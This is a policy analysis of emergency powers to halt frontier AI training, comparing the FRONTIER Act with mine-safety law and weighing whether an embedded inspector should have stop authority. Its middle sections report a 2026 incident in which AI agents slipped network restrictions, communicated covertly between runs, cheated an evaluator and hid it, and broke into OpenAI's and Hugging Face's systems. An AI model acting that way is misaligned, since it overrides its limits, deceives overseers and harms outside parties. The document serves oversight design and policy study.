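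Suppose a verifier concludes that a model still in training has learned to switch off the software that monitors it, and could soon attack other companies' networks. If the verifier considers this an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at the latest. The 72 hours begin when the verifier reaches that conclusion, so a verifier that is unsure could investigate for weeks before the deadline applies. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond, and training can continue in the meantime unless the company stops it.

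The verifier is in much the same position as the OSHA inspector at the highway cut. But the OSH Act lets workers sue over an arbitrary refusal to seek an injunction, while section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which covers emergency orders, gives no one a similar way to challenge the Secretary of Commerce for failing to act.

A verifier's duty to refer applies only if the developer isn't keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the bill defines "acceptable" by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Unlike a mine inspector, the verifier therefore has to weigh benefits against risk before being obliged to report. This is odd, because the Secretary could issue an order without weighing the benefits. A cautious verifier would presumably report the danger anyway.

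The bill gives verifiers good reasons to report problems. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it adequately. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

The process is slower for less urgent problems. A verifier that decides an earlier favorable assessment is no longer valid has seven days to report this to the government and the developer. The developer then has up to 21 days to send the government its response, along with the verifier's opinion of that response. The process can therefore take up to four weeks, which may be reasonable when the problem is a weak security policy but is a long time in a two-month training run.

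Smaller frontier developers wouldn't need a verifier, although the Secretary could still issue orders against them. They would have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model, but they might have no outsider on site to notice a danger that the company had missed or kept quiet about.

### What the Secretary could order

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model. The Secretary would first have to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but wouldn't need that official's agreement. A critique of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions but gives the holder a long list of rules to write. Because the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, the post needn't stay empty while the Senate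 delays, as the Bureau of Mines directorship did around 1970, but the Secretary's main technical adviser would also owe the job to the Secretary.

Every stop would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem and respond. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary could skip those steps by explaining why in writing. The order takes effect when the developer receives it, so once the Secretary has decided, it could work almost as quickly as a mine inspector's order. Most of the delay would come before the decision, in getting the verifier's concern from the company to the Secretary.

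The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and rule. The provisional order would expire after 45 days or seven days after the ruling, whichever came first. For example, if the developer requested a hearing on day 3 and lost on day 33, the order would end on day 40. By then the Secretary could have replaced it with a final order, which would require a full written finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding based on the facts at the time.

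No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except to hear a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, a judge might never consider whether the danger was real. The Secretary also wouldn't have to publish a provisional order, though congressional committees would get a copy within three days. A developer could therefore lose more than six weeks of training without a judge or the public examining the reasons. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order over the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

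Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge can suspend or cancel the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A developer that doesn't ask for a hearing might get to court sooner, because the Secretary could then issue a final order after ten days without first ruling on the hearing.

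### Section 8 and the Mine Act, clause by clause

The table compares the July text of section 8 with section 107(a) of the Mine Act and the provisions that support it.

| Clause | Mine Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Any authorized inspector | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Duty to act | The inspector must issue an order after finding an imminent danger | The Secretary may issue one |
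| Harm | Death or serious physical harm, even to one person | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| How soon | Before the operator can fix the problem | The risk must be "present or impending" |
| Warning first | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time |
| What stops | Work in the area where the danger exists | All or part of the model's training, release or internal use |
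| How it ends | An authorized official finds that the danger and its causes are gone | It expires, or the Secretary lifts it |
| First hearing | Before a judge at the independent Mine Review Commission | Before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses |
| Temporary relief from a court | None during the challenge | None against a provisional order; possible against a final one |
| Disobedience | Fines and possible imprisonment | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if willful |

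The most obvious difference is who decides, but whether that person must act or only may is nearly as important. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must stop the work, even if the operator is important or the timing is bad. The Secretary of Commerce could agree that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and still decline to stop it. Cabinet secretaries have to consider the economy and foreign rivals, and the Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business. The Interior Department had a similar conflict over mining until 1977.

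The bill also sets a much higher threshold for harm. A foreseeable accident on the scale of Upper Big Branch, with 31 people killed or seriously injured, wouldn't meet the bill's test unless it also threatened a billion dollars' worth of property. The harm must also come about in one of several ways, such as the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or escaping its developer's control. A high threshold makes more sense for a secretary's emergency power than for an inspector's, but it would leave many serious dangers to ordinary enforcement.

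The bill's wording on timing, however, is looser than the Mine Act's, because it doesn't depend on whether harm could occur before the danger can be corrected. Read literally, a "present" risk could include a model that exists today and might help someone build a weapon in two years. A developer would reply that the word "imminent" must be given some meaning, and a court would probably agree, as the Mine Review Commission did in Utah Power & Light.

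Section 8 may not clearly cover a model's first training run, though the bill's sponsors evidently meant it to apply during development. The bill defines a frontier model as one that has already used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and that people can obtain or use in commerce. A developer could argue that a new model halfway through its first run meets neither condition. The government could answer that the bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it has begun to train such a model, which would make little sense if a model in training didn't count as a frontier model. The government's reading seems better, but Congress could avoid the dispute by rewriting the definition.

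The Secretary could tailor an order much as a mine inspector chooses which part of a mine to clear. One order might let training continue on computers with no internet connection, while another might stop the company's own staff from using the model to write code. Orders would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so a developer couldn't get around an order by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

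Penalties of $10 million a day would make an order hard to ignore. That is more than twice the average daily revenue of a company that has just reached $5 billion in revenue over three years. As in mining, the developer would be breaking the law as soon as it disobeyed, and the government could ask a court for an injunction afterwards. Neither law compensates a company for its losses if the order turns out to be wrong.

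Section 8 would also make it harder to give the same power to anyone else in the federal government, because it would be the only legal way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Mine Act gives its closure power to an "authorized representative" of the Secretary, which includes inspectors, but section 8 gives the final authority to the Secretary and doesn't mention representatives. Department heads can often delegate their powers anyway, but a developer that received an order from a federal inspector would have a good argument that it was unenforceable. To make sure inspectors had the power, Congress would have to change the bill before passing it or later pass another law that expressly referred to section 8.

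The bill may well change. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Trahan and four others. The House sent it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would create an Office of AI Security and reportedly guarantee verifiers embedded access, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If so, an embedded evaluator could have a legal duty to warn the government, a duty that was not among the September letter's requests.

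### Other proposals for emergency powers

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, shortly after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident involving its own models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

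The Secretary could act only after an incident on the bill's list, such as a system resisting a lawful shutdown order, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The power is therefore more like the order mine inspectors use to control a site after an accident than the one they use to prevent an accident. The power covers models in use but not training runs. A developer would have 48 hours to appeal to the Secretary, who would have five days to decide, and the order would stay in force during the appeal. The bill sets no limit on how long an order could last.

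The Kill Switch bill would require companies to build and maintain the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and the government would check that they had obeyed an order. Section 8 largely leaves the developer to work out how to stop. A quarry foreman needs only to wave the excavator driver away from the rock face, but a company may have copies of a model running in many places and may not have practiced turning them all off.

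The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as they stood in July. A Homeland Security order that rested on an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable under section 8, because the Kill Switch bill doesn't refer to that section. This would be easy to fix in advance, but if it were missed, it could block a needed order during an emergency.

Other proposals are less detailed. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline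 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

California may move sooner than Congress. On November 18 the state published recommendations that included independent checks during training and the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on them from January, according to the Bureau of AI. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That list doesn't include emergency shutdowns, and the provision making section 8 the only route applies to federal officials. California could therefore perhaps keep a shutdown power, even if it lost the audits it would use to decide when to order a shutdown.

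The Bureau of AI criticizes California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" for not specifying what evidence would be enough. The criticism is fair for proposals at this stage, though a precise number isn't essential. Mine inspectors have worked for decades with a definition that depends on judgment, and MSHA lost in court when it told an inspector to issue orders at a fixed methane reading. But those inspectors could learn from a long history of explosions and roof falls, and commissioners gradually explained what the definition meant. The first official to use an AI shutdown power would have little comparable history or guidance.

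None of these American proposals was law by late November. Congress had moved slowly. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where the Commission considers this "necessary and appropriate." It can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern that the model could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or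 €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission depends on other people to notice the danger. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a model they suspect poses a specific risk. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary, or appoint outside experts to evaluate it. None of these experts can restrict the model themselves. Like the verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, they report their findings to someone else, who decides whether to restrict it.

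The Act sets no deadline for that decision. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding promises instead of a restriction. This process seems a sensible way to correct a weak safety policy, but it isn't designed for a danger that may be hours away.

The Commission's power to restrict a model also concerns the European market, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Providers of the most capable models do have some duties before release, such as notifying the Commission, which can fine them for neglecting these duties. But the Commission has no express power to order a developer to stop a training run. If a run in California alarmed the Commission, it could warn the developer that it might keep the finished model out of Europe. The developer might pause to avoid losing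 European customers, or it might finish the run and dispute any restriction later.

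## Should an individual inspector be able to halt a training run?

An inspector who could single-handedly halt a training run would act sooner than an agency's leaders, but would sometimes halt one unnecessarily. The case for this power is strong when a stop is short and covers only part of a developer's work, but much weaker when one person could idle an entire run for weeks. The best evidence comes from an incident at OpenAI in mid-2026, when staff saw warning signs three times before anyone stopped the activity that caused them.

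### Eight weeks of warning signs

The incident involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that the company had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up.

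The agents were mostly trying to cheat on very difficult tests. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission | No one recognizes the wider significance |
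| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which responders trace to the agents' messages | On-call staff decide that the test needn't stop |
| July 4–8 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service | Security staff rebuild the service, and testing resumes |
| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI hasn't yet noticed |
| July 19 | Another security alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and investigating |

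The June decision is awkward for people who want front-line staff to have the power to stop work. The staff on call apparently had the authority to stop the test and were looking at the right activity, but they let it continue, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's leaders did no better. The people in charge of the response in early July didn't know about the agents' message exchange or why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Rebuilding the service interrupted the tests and happened to erase the messages, but this achieved little because nobody had worked out what was wrong, and the agents were communicating again by July 8.

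OpenAI has since concluded that it should have responded sooner. It also found that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. As at Upper Big Branch, people who could have stopped the danger didn't recognize it. An outside inspector might have connected the May observation with the June alert, but only with access to both teams' records.

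### The case for the inspector

The agents found a way into Hugging Face on a Friday and had wide access to its systems by Sunday. An inspector who recognized what was happening could order a halt within minutes, while a request that had to pass through a regional office, lawyers and a cabinet secretary might still be pending on Monday. OpenAI's plans also support acting quickly, because the company eventually wants software to shut down the most severe cases without waiting for a person.

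Inspectors would also be closer to the evidence. The safety lab Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behavior arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An inspector inside the company can ask the engineer who set up the run. An agency's leaders would get a summary, and in July OpenAI's own leaders were missing the details.

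Inspectors might find it easier than leaders to resist commercial and political pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. With that much money committed, a cabinet secretary who considers halting a run will hear from investors as well as safety experts. An inspector on a government salary has less reason to listen to the investors. In mining, pattern notices stopped under one administration while inspectors went on issuing other orders.

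An inspector who spends every day at a company faces pressure from the people there. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht worries that evaluators who get on well with a developer's staff will be reluctant to confront them. Rotating inspectors between companies would help, though each inspector would have to learn how the new company works.

### The case for the agency's leaders

Few people can do this work. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can. Outsiders can pool expertise in detecting "scheming," when a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but few people specialize in that either. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. An agency would struggle to cover several developers around the clock with people it trusted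 to halt a run alone. It could more easily gather its few experts at headquarters to advise on every case.

Experts also disagree about what the warning signs mean. The UN panel said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery.

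Their disagreement matters more for what should happen after a halt than for whether to order one. On either view, the agents were somewhere they shouldn't have been. A mine inspector can close an area without first deciding whose fault the danger is. But many signs will be harder to interpret than a break-in, such as an odd passage in a model's reasoning that might be the first evidence of deception or might mean nothing.

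A developer could also lose its position because of a mistaken halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, without making the world safer. A quarry that closes for a week rarely faces a comparable loss. But a dangerous model could also do far more harm than a falling rock, so there is reason for care both in halting a run and in letting it continue.

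Finally, inspectors differ in how strict they are, and the first ones at AI developers would have few precedents to keep their decisions consistent. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one strict inspector could put a single company at a lasting disadvantage. Leaders who see every case are better placed to treat companies alike.

### What the proposals would allow

Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to proposing front-line stop power. They want an independent team inside each frontier developer, with the same access as an employee and money from a pooled fund. The team could halt a short, published list of actions:

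- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to contain them

A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop a training run would not report to the chief executive. This process would be slower than a mine inspector's order because the stop comes at the end.

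The list covers starting a large run but doesn't mention halting one already under way. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training runs, so only the entry on sandboxes would have clearly applied. For a later stage, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, a fast appeal, and a review of the supervisor's decisions not to act. Such a review might have caught the June 27 decision before the agents got into Hugging Face.

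They would start with contracts, but admit that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move its work abroad. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

Leicht would have outside evaluators work inside the developers, where they could investigate and report but not halt a run. They would have the phone number of an official who could intervene, and the government would decide separately on any further action. Leicht thinks outside organizations have more of the necessary expertise than the government does, and that putting officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

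He would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, so he would begin with the White House telling developers what it wants. He expects them to comply rather than sue, though he concedes that such arrangements are "not precisely constitutional." A phone call from the White House can be as fast as an inspector's order. But the official has no duty to act, and a company that gives in to informal pressure has no order to appeal.

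Another approach is continuous supervision, modeled on how regulators watch the largest banks. The same staff would follow one developer for a long time, and they could demand almost any record and largely choose what to investigate. This is expensive, but there are few frontier developers to supervise. People who know a company well should recognize a strange result sooner, though they may also come to share its managers' assumptions. Continuous supervision doesn't by itself settle who can order a stop, since bank examiners work this way and still have to ask senior officials for one.

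AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to records and computer systems. The proposal deliberately gives them no power to halt work, since neither country would plausibly let a rival's inspector stop its most valuable project. Read-only access is sensible for domestic inspectors too, because attackers would want to steal an account that can shut down a training run. An inspector with read-only access can still order a halt and leave the company's engineers to carry it out, as happens in a mine.

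Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessment and clear procedures for escalating a concern. Those procedures could bring a concern to an official with the power to halt a training run, but somebody would first have to create that power.

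### Fitting the Mine Act to a training run

Under the Mine Act, a danger is imminent if it could kill or badly hurt someone before the operator can fix it. A crew can bring down loose rock in a day or two, but nobody knows how long it would take to stop a model from deceiving its developers, or whether current methods can do it. Read literally, the Act's test could make almost any serious fault in a model an imminent danger, because the fault might never be fixed. An AI law would need its own time limit, such as harm within days, much as the Mine Review Commission added one for mines.

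How soon a model could do harm also depends on the kind of training. In pretraining, a language model learns mainly by predicting text and takes no actions, so it is unlikely to hurt anyone until somebody uses, releases or steals it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The model often works as an agent with access to software, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet during such training. An inspector therefore usually has time to consult senior officials about a pretraining run, but may not when agents are being trained.

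The "area" to close is harder to define for a training run than for a quarry. An inspector could close off a group of agents, a whole run, or the cluster of connected computers that the run uses. OpenAI's agents crossed all of these boundaries, exchanging information between runs and getting into other parts of the company's systems. According to Axios, a different model in a separate test then used what earlier agents had left behind. Halting only the run where someone first noticed a problem wouldn't have contained it.

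An inspector might have to stop everything the agents could have reached and then reopen most of it within hours, as the inspector at the M-Class mine did after the carbon monoxide report. The order might also have to cover the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

The Mine Act lets people into a closed area if they are needed to remove the danger. AI engineers may have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it, so a complete ban on using it could prevent the repair. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied models' behavior in smaller runs. An inspector's order could allow similar work in an isolated system. It should also specify which AI models may help. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could direct a company's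 own agents to search its records, but relying on the model under suspicion would be unwise.

A mine inspector can lift a closure order only after finding that both the danger and its causes are gone. By that standard, OpenAI should not have resumed testing when it did in July. It had blocked a known route and removed the agents' access, but it hadn't dealt with whatever led them to look for new routes.

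Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) offers a possible test for restarting. A developer should be able to say with confidence that:

- training didn't give the model an incentive to subvert its developers
- strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so
- it never tried while in use inside the company
- monitoring would detect such reasoning

This test is thorough but slow. Apollo is examining much the same questions in a four-month pilot at OpenAI. A halt that lasted until a developer had established all four claims could outlast the training run. For a short halt, an inspector could require only that the company find out how the agents escaped, close that route, and have working monitoring on whatever it restarts. The full test is better suited to leaders deciding whether to extend a stop.

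### What a pause costs

A company can halt a training run without losing most of the work already done. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the other information needed to continue, such as its place in the schedule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a run on 512 chips that saves a checkpoint every five to ten minutes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time needed to save one to under ten seconds on models with up to 40 billion parameters. Cutting the power loses the work done since the last checkpoint, but engineers can avoid almost all of that loss by saving a checkpoint just before they stop the run.

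Large training runs already stop often. *MoFa* (2025) explains that a single failed chip can halt the whole job, and that the standard remedy is to resume from a checkpoint. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate from Meta's experience that a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting all the chips took up to ten minutes, which left only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training. Their newer method lets unaffected groups of chips carry on, which raised that share to 80 percent. A ten-minute halt by an inspector would therefore lose about as much training time as an ordinary fault.

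Checkpoints can also be evidence if they survive. In the 512-chip example, the software keeps only the last three and deletes older ones automatically, so a checkpoint from before a fault appeared could be gone within half an hour. Frontier developers may well keep more, but an inspector's order should require them to preserve whatever checkpoints they have.

Longer halts are expensive because the chips sit idle. At an assumed cost of $3 an hour each, 100,000 chips cost $300,000 an hour.

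| Length of halt | Cost of 100,000 idle chips |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $50,000 |
| 1 day | $7.2 million |
| 72 hours | $21.6 million |
| 2 weeks | About $101 million |
| 45 days, the limit for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | $324 million |

The true cost could be lower, because a developer can often use the chips for other work, or higher, because a halt may delay a product. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, each day of delay would cost about $7 million in sales, roughly as much as the idle chips.

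Developers can survive long pauses. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it had moved resources to safety. According to Liu, the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity being monitored. Some commentators suspected that safety was an excuse for a disappointing training run. Liu notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether it was, but an inspector with access to the run could.

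### An illustration: wait for approval or stop at once?

The figures in this example are invented, except for the idle-chip cost worked out above. Suppose inspectors want to halt a training run on 100 occasions, and senior officials take a day to approve each halt. The danger is real on five of those occasions. In each real case, the extra day has a 2 percent chance of leading to $1 billion of harm.

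If the inspectors have to wait, the expected harm is 5 × 2% × $1 billion, or $100 million. If they can stop each run at once, the 95 false alarms each idle 100,000 chips for a day, which costs 95 × $7.2 million, or $684 million. The five real cases add nothing to that cost, because officials would halt those runs anyway and the company would probably have to redo the extra day's work. On these assumptions, waiting is much cheaper.

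The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected harm from waiting | Cost of false stops | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $100 million | $684 million | Wait |
| 30 of the 100 dangers are real | $600 million | $504 million | Stop at once |
| The harm would be $10 billion | $1 billion | $684 million | Stop at once |
| The chance of harm during the wait is 20% | $1 billion | $684 million | Stop at once |
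| Delayed sales double the cost of a halt | $100 million | $1.37 billion | Wait |
| Approval takes an hour | About $4 million | $28.5 million | Wait |
| The halt covers only 1,000 chips | $100 million | $6.8 million | Stop at once |

Stopping at once is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Here *p* is the share of alarms that are real, *q* is the chance that waiting causes harm when an alarm is real, *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost of idling the chips during the wait. With the starting figures, about 26% of inspectors' alarms would need to be real.

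If risk builds up evenly over time, faster approval makes the choice less important but doesn't change the answer. Cutting the approval time from a day to an hour divides both the danger of waiting and the cost of a halt by 24. Supporters of letting inspectors halt a run themselves therefore need to show that inspectors are right often enough, that the harm is large and close enough, or that a halt costs little, and not just that leaders are slow.

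The size of the halt makes the biggest difference in the table. If an inspector stops a test on 1,000 chips instead of a run on 100,000, a false alarm costs a hundredth as much. With $1 billion of harm at stake, stopping at once would then be the better choice if the inspector were right more than about once in 280 times. If the harm were only $10 million, the inspector would again need to be right 26 times in 100.

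The June 27 decision at OpenAI was probably one of these cheaper cases. Staff were deciding whether to stop a cybersecurity test, which presumably used far fewer chips than a frontier training run. They would have been justified in stopping it even if they thought the alert was probably harmless, as long as they saw some chance of serious damage. It is harder to judge whether the May signs justified a halt, because they appeared during training, when a halt may have cost much more.

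This illustration assumes that officials always make the right decision after a day, which favors waiting. It treats ten disasters costing $1 billion each as being as bad as one costing $10 billion, although society might recover from the ten more easily. It also ignores that developers might become more careful, or more secretive, if they knew an inspector could stop them. And nobody yet has good estimates of how often AI inspectors would be right.

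### Narrower powers and shorter holds

Because a smaller halt costs much less, one compromise is to let an inspector stop agents but leave decisions about whole training runs to the agency's leaders. Railroad regulation similarly separates the power to stop single cars from the power to stop whole fleets. An inspector at OpenAI could have cut off the agents' access to outside systems in May while the rest of the training continued. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where training consists largely of agents attempting tasks, so an order to stop every agent would also stop the run. The law could address this by letting the inspector stop only agents that have left their sandbox or that share systems with agents that have.

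An inspector could order a short hold on a whole run, which would lapse unless a senior official confirmed it. The official's approval would come after the order, unlike in the Senate's 1970 bill, which set a 72-hour limit. With a one-day limit, a mistaken hold on 100,000 chips would cost at most about $7 million, compared with about $21 million for 72 hours.

A day may be too short to understand the problem, though. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to connect the signs, and it fixed the wrong thing during its interruption in early July. If a hold lapses automatically, a run could restart because an official was busy or the post was vacant. Requiring the official to give written reasons for restarting would reduce that risk. The law should also stop an inspector from ordering repeated holds on the same evidence.

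Under OpenAI's new internal rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff seem to have asked whether there was enough reason to stop. If the new rule had been in place and the alert had counted as severe, the burden of proof would have been on those who wanted to continue. A law could let an inspector invoke the same rule to halt only the activity behind the alert.

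An agency could also list the events that justify a halt. Obvious entries would be agents reaching the internet without permission, communicating between runs that should be separate, or altering the records of what they did. OpenAI's staff saw evidence of the first two in May but didn't understand what it meant. With a list, they wouldn't have needed to understand the evidence to know that it justified a halt.

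Some of these events seem to be rare. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents, or about one per 35,000 records, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. But if only a break-in could trigger a halt, the halt would come too late, and adding earlier signs, such as an agent probing the limits of its sandbox, would produce more false alarms. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that someone could write the list of triggers so narrowly that it never applies. Congress would need to put the triggers in the law itself, or clearly authorize the agency to set them, to avoid the problem MSHA had with its fixed methane reading.

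Requiring two inspectors to sign an order would reduce the effect of one person's bad judgment. If each wrongly called for a halt in 10 percent of harmless cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so in only 1 percent. But if each recognized 80 percent of real dangers, both would recognize only 64 percent. Their mistakes wouldn't be independent, since they would read the same records and might have trained together, so the second signature would prevent fewer wrongful halts than this calculation suggests. Waiting for it would also delay the order.

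Requiring two signatures makes more sense for letting a dangerous activity continue than for stopping it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest "two keys" for a decision to run a system that acts faster than people can respond. The same rule could apply to restarting after a halt, when there is more time and the company has a strong interest in getting back to work. In early July, OpenAI's security team thought it had fixed the problem, and testing resumed. A second person who knew what another team had seen in May might have refused to approve the restart.
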